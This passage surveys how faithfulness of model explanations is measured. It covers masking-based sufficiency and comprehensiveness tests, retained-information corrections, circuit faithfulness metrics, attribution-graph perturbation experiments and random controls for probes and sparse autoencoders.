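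Hase and colleagues disagree with the usual account of distribution shift. They argue that in a trained model, the change in words clearly caused the drop in confidence, because nothing else changed. The problem is that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but it also partly reflects the random seed.

One study compared five ways to remove words, using ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two datasets. The models stayed most accurate when the mask symbol replaced the removed words or when attention to them was blocked. On one of the datasets, cutting the words out of the sentence lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention to them, and replacing them with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask symbol. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points worse when another model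 filled the gaps with plausible words. That drop does not necessarily mean the text was unfamiliar, since a plausible filler word can add evidence for the wrong label.

Their remedy is to add a second copy of every training example with most of its words removed at random. This cost 0.7 points of accuracy on average and made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on text with gaps. It also changed the explanation scores considerably. The table shows scores in percentage points for SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage):

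| Words chosen by | SNLI sufficiency, ordinary model | SNLI sufficiency, trained on gaps | BoolQ comprehensiveness, ordinary model | BoolQ comprehensiveness, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best. Local search improves such sets step by step. On ordinary SNLI models, both found a few words that left the model slightly more confident than the whole text did. After the models had trained on text with words removed, the best sets left them about 14 points less confident than the whole text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text makes these scores easier to optimise. However, the two results come from different models,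 so some of the change may come from how the models use the words. The extra training also affected the ranking of methods, with LIME moving from seventh to fourth of eight on SNLI sufficiency.

### Models trained for masking

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* extends this idea by masking tokens during fine-tuning. Half of each batch stays intact, and the other half has a random share of its tokens masked, from none to all. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way did as well on complete text as ordinary ones. With every token masked, they did as well as always guessing the most common class, while ordinary models did worse.

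Random gaps differ from gaps selected using a heatmap, so the team also compared the model's internal activity on the test texts with its activity on masked validation texts, separately for each attribution method. In a statistical test, only the models fine-tuned with masking consistently showed no sign that the masked texts were unfamiliar to them, although this doesn't prove that the texts were familiar.

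To score a heatmap, the team masks the top tenth of the tokens, recomputes the heatmap on what is left, masks the next tenth, and so on. A score of 0 means the masking order is no better than random, and 100 means the first step alone reduces performance to the level of fully masked text. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, scores ranged from −12 for signed gradient times input to 187 for a search that looks for the best masking order. Leave-one-out, which is occlusion with one token at a time, reached 171. Scores can exceed 100 because masking only the words that support the right label can push the model to the wrong one. The two leading methods both work by masking, and the search directly optimises the test score, so the test's design partly explains their lead.

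Unlike F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes a separate copy of the network, this test applies to the model people will use, provided the fine-tuned version is deployed. But it requires control over training, and it was developed for masked language models, whereas most chatbots use another type that writes text one token at a time.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds masking into the training of a generative model. The 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so it has already been trained on inputs where a mask stands for a missing token. The paper calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how an intervention changes the output (agreement), and if the intervention is of a kind that training covered (validity).

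Steerling-8B computes an occlusion score for each token by replacing it with a mask and measuring the change in the output. Masking a single token therefore always agrees with its score, because the test repeats the same measurement. Training on masks makes the test valid, but the test can still disagree with the scores when several tokens are redundant. Each of these tokens scores near zero, although masking all of them changes the output.

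Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Developers who train their own models may therefore be able to get valid attributions without losing much performance, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

### Masking that retains equal amounts of text

For existing models, some researchers remove tokens probabilistically. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, Zhao and Shan's versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, treat each token's attribution score as a probability. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it); otherwise, the embedding is set to zeros. In Soft-NC, the same token has an 80 per cent chance of having its embedding set to zeros. Both tests then measure how much the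 model's next-token predictions change.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher scores overall retains more of the text. Suppose method A gives four words scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, and method B gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The ranking is identical, but A keeps 1.2 words on average and B keeps 2, so B will probably get the better Soft-NS score. On film reviews from IMDb, with the language model Llama, the differences were much larger:

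| Scores from | Expected tokens retained | Original Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting each token's representation to zero. The random scores came second of eight, ahead of every established method, because they retained the most text.

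The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For a target of 0.5, α is 0.5 for method A, and taking the square roots of A's scores gives exactly B's scores. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve. With the corrected Soft-NS on IMDb, random scores fell to last place and Value Zeroing rose from last into the top two.

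The corrected comprehensiveness score is less convincing. On SST-2, random scores ranked first for one of the two main models and second for the other. With a larger version of Llama, random scores beat DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on average across five datasets. Huang and Chan acknowledge that most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5, and that zeroed embeddings may still be unlike natural text.

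Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected comprehensiveness on both main models, but this is weak evidence in its favour. Huang and Chan chose how many model layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by comparing corrected scores across several values. On one model, the lead also depends on BoolQ, where scores were several times higher than on the other datasets, and Grad-ELLM drops to fourth without it.

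### Both checks in a 2026 paper

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reason about images in text. It defines an attribution as faithful if removing its top tokens lowers the likelihood of the model's response as quickly as possible. The paper's method, VTRACE, balances its scores for image and text tokens by masking each group and measuring that same likelihood. The paper then evaluates VTRACE with deletion and insertion.

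The balancing step cannot explain the whole result, because it leaves the order of the image tokens unchanged. In a test on one benchmark that removed only image tokens, VTRACE still had the best deletion score (0.352, against 0.384 for the runner-up). This supports the ranking to the extent that removal measures faithfulness, which the definition assumes.

The same paper also uses visual inspection. In one photograph, an older approach ranks a patch of an officer's cap 164th of 176, while adding up all paths through the model's written reasoning raises it to second. Yuan and colleagues call the cap critical evidence that the older approach missed. The new rank is an improvement only if the model relied on the cap, not just because a person would certainly look at it.

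### Circuits that depend on how researchers remove the rest

A token heatmap does not show what the model does with the tokens. To find out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a particular task. They usually test a circuit by leaving it intact, replacing the activations in the rest of the network, and checking whether the model still performs the task. This is a sufficiency test on internal components, and like removing pixels, it requires a replacement value.

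*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of components outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences containing three different names. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and found that the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the full model's preference.

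Other reasonable choices gave results above 100 per cent or below zero. Cutting individual connections between components, which matches how Wang and colleagues specified the circuit, raised the result substantially. Replacing activity at every token position lowered it. Using activity from a single other sentence instead of an average also lowered it, although the difference was not statistically significant for connections.

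The circuit's score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80 per cent, while calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 50 and 200, which average 125. On real sentences, a few percentages reached the tens of thousands, so a good average can hide many sentences on which the circuit does not match the model.

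Miller and colleagues also used tiny models with a known answer, which were compiled from written code rather than trained. One model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only for information about each character's position. Replacing the activity on that connection with activity from another input preserves the positions, so the model still works. Replacing it with zeros erases them, and the model fails. Whether the connection counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on the replacement.

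An earlier study tested three automatic search methods against an answer key, the circuit defined by replacement with zeros. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit, but all three took their replacements from other inputs. Miller and colleagues defined the answer key with the same kind of replacement the methods used and had all three methods work on connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the apparent failure had come largely from the answer key. Miller and colleagues advise choosing the replacement to fit the question, with zeros for studies that include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and averages for studies that take that behavior for granted.

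### Perturbing an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, look for finer parts than whole components. They train a substitute for some of the model's layers, built from millions of "features" that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how the active features influence each other and the output. The weight of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

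$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the activity of s, and w is the slope of t's input with respect to that activity. This is gradient times input, applied between features instead of from pixels to a class. The researchers hold the attention pattern fixed, which makes the relationship linear, so the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. For the graphs, the team adds correction terms that guarantee an exact match with the original's output, so the match is no evidence that a graph is right. The team therefore tests graphs by perturbation, reversing the activity of a group of features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph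 predicts.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, calculates 36 + 59. The graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The team warns against reading too much into matches like the 98. Overall, it describes its perturbation results as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

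These experiments are good evidence that the chosen features affect the output along roughly the predicted paths, but weaker evidence that a graph is complete. The researchers kept attention fixed during the perturbations too, so the test could not reveal effects that work by changing where the model attends. They suspect such an effect in a prompt that asks for the initials of "National Digital Analytics Group", where "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through features and add them to the graphs.

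The labels given to internal features need separate evidence. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its score could correctly predict the effect of changing it even if the label is misleading.

### Random controls for internal components

Randomisation tests showed that some image heatmaps look convincing whatever the network has learned, and studies of language models have found a similar problem with probes. Probes are small classifiers that read information, such as grammar, from a model's internal representations. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes did this with high accuracy even when the researchers had randomised those representations. A probe's success is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the information, let alone that it uses it.

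They also cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues of sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features much as Anthropic's substitute does. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds found different features, and random versions did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests, one of which edits features to change the model's behaviour. The study randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model, so the result mainly counts against those tests.

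It also means that changing a model's output by altering a feature proves little unless altering a random feature changes the output less. This objection applies less to the addition experiment, because the graph predicted which part of the calculation would go wrong, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to make the last digit wrong while leaving the size of the sum almost right.
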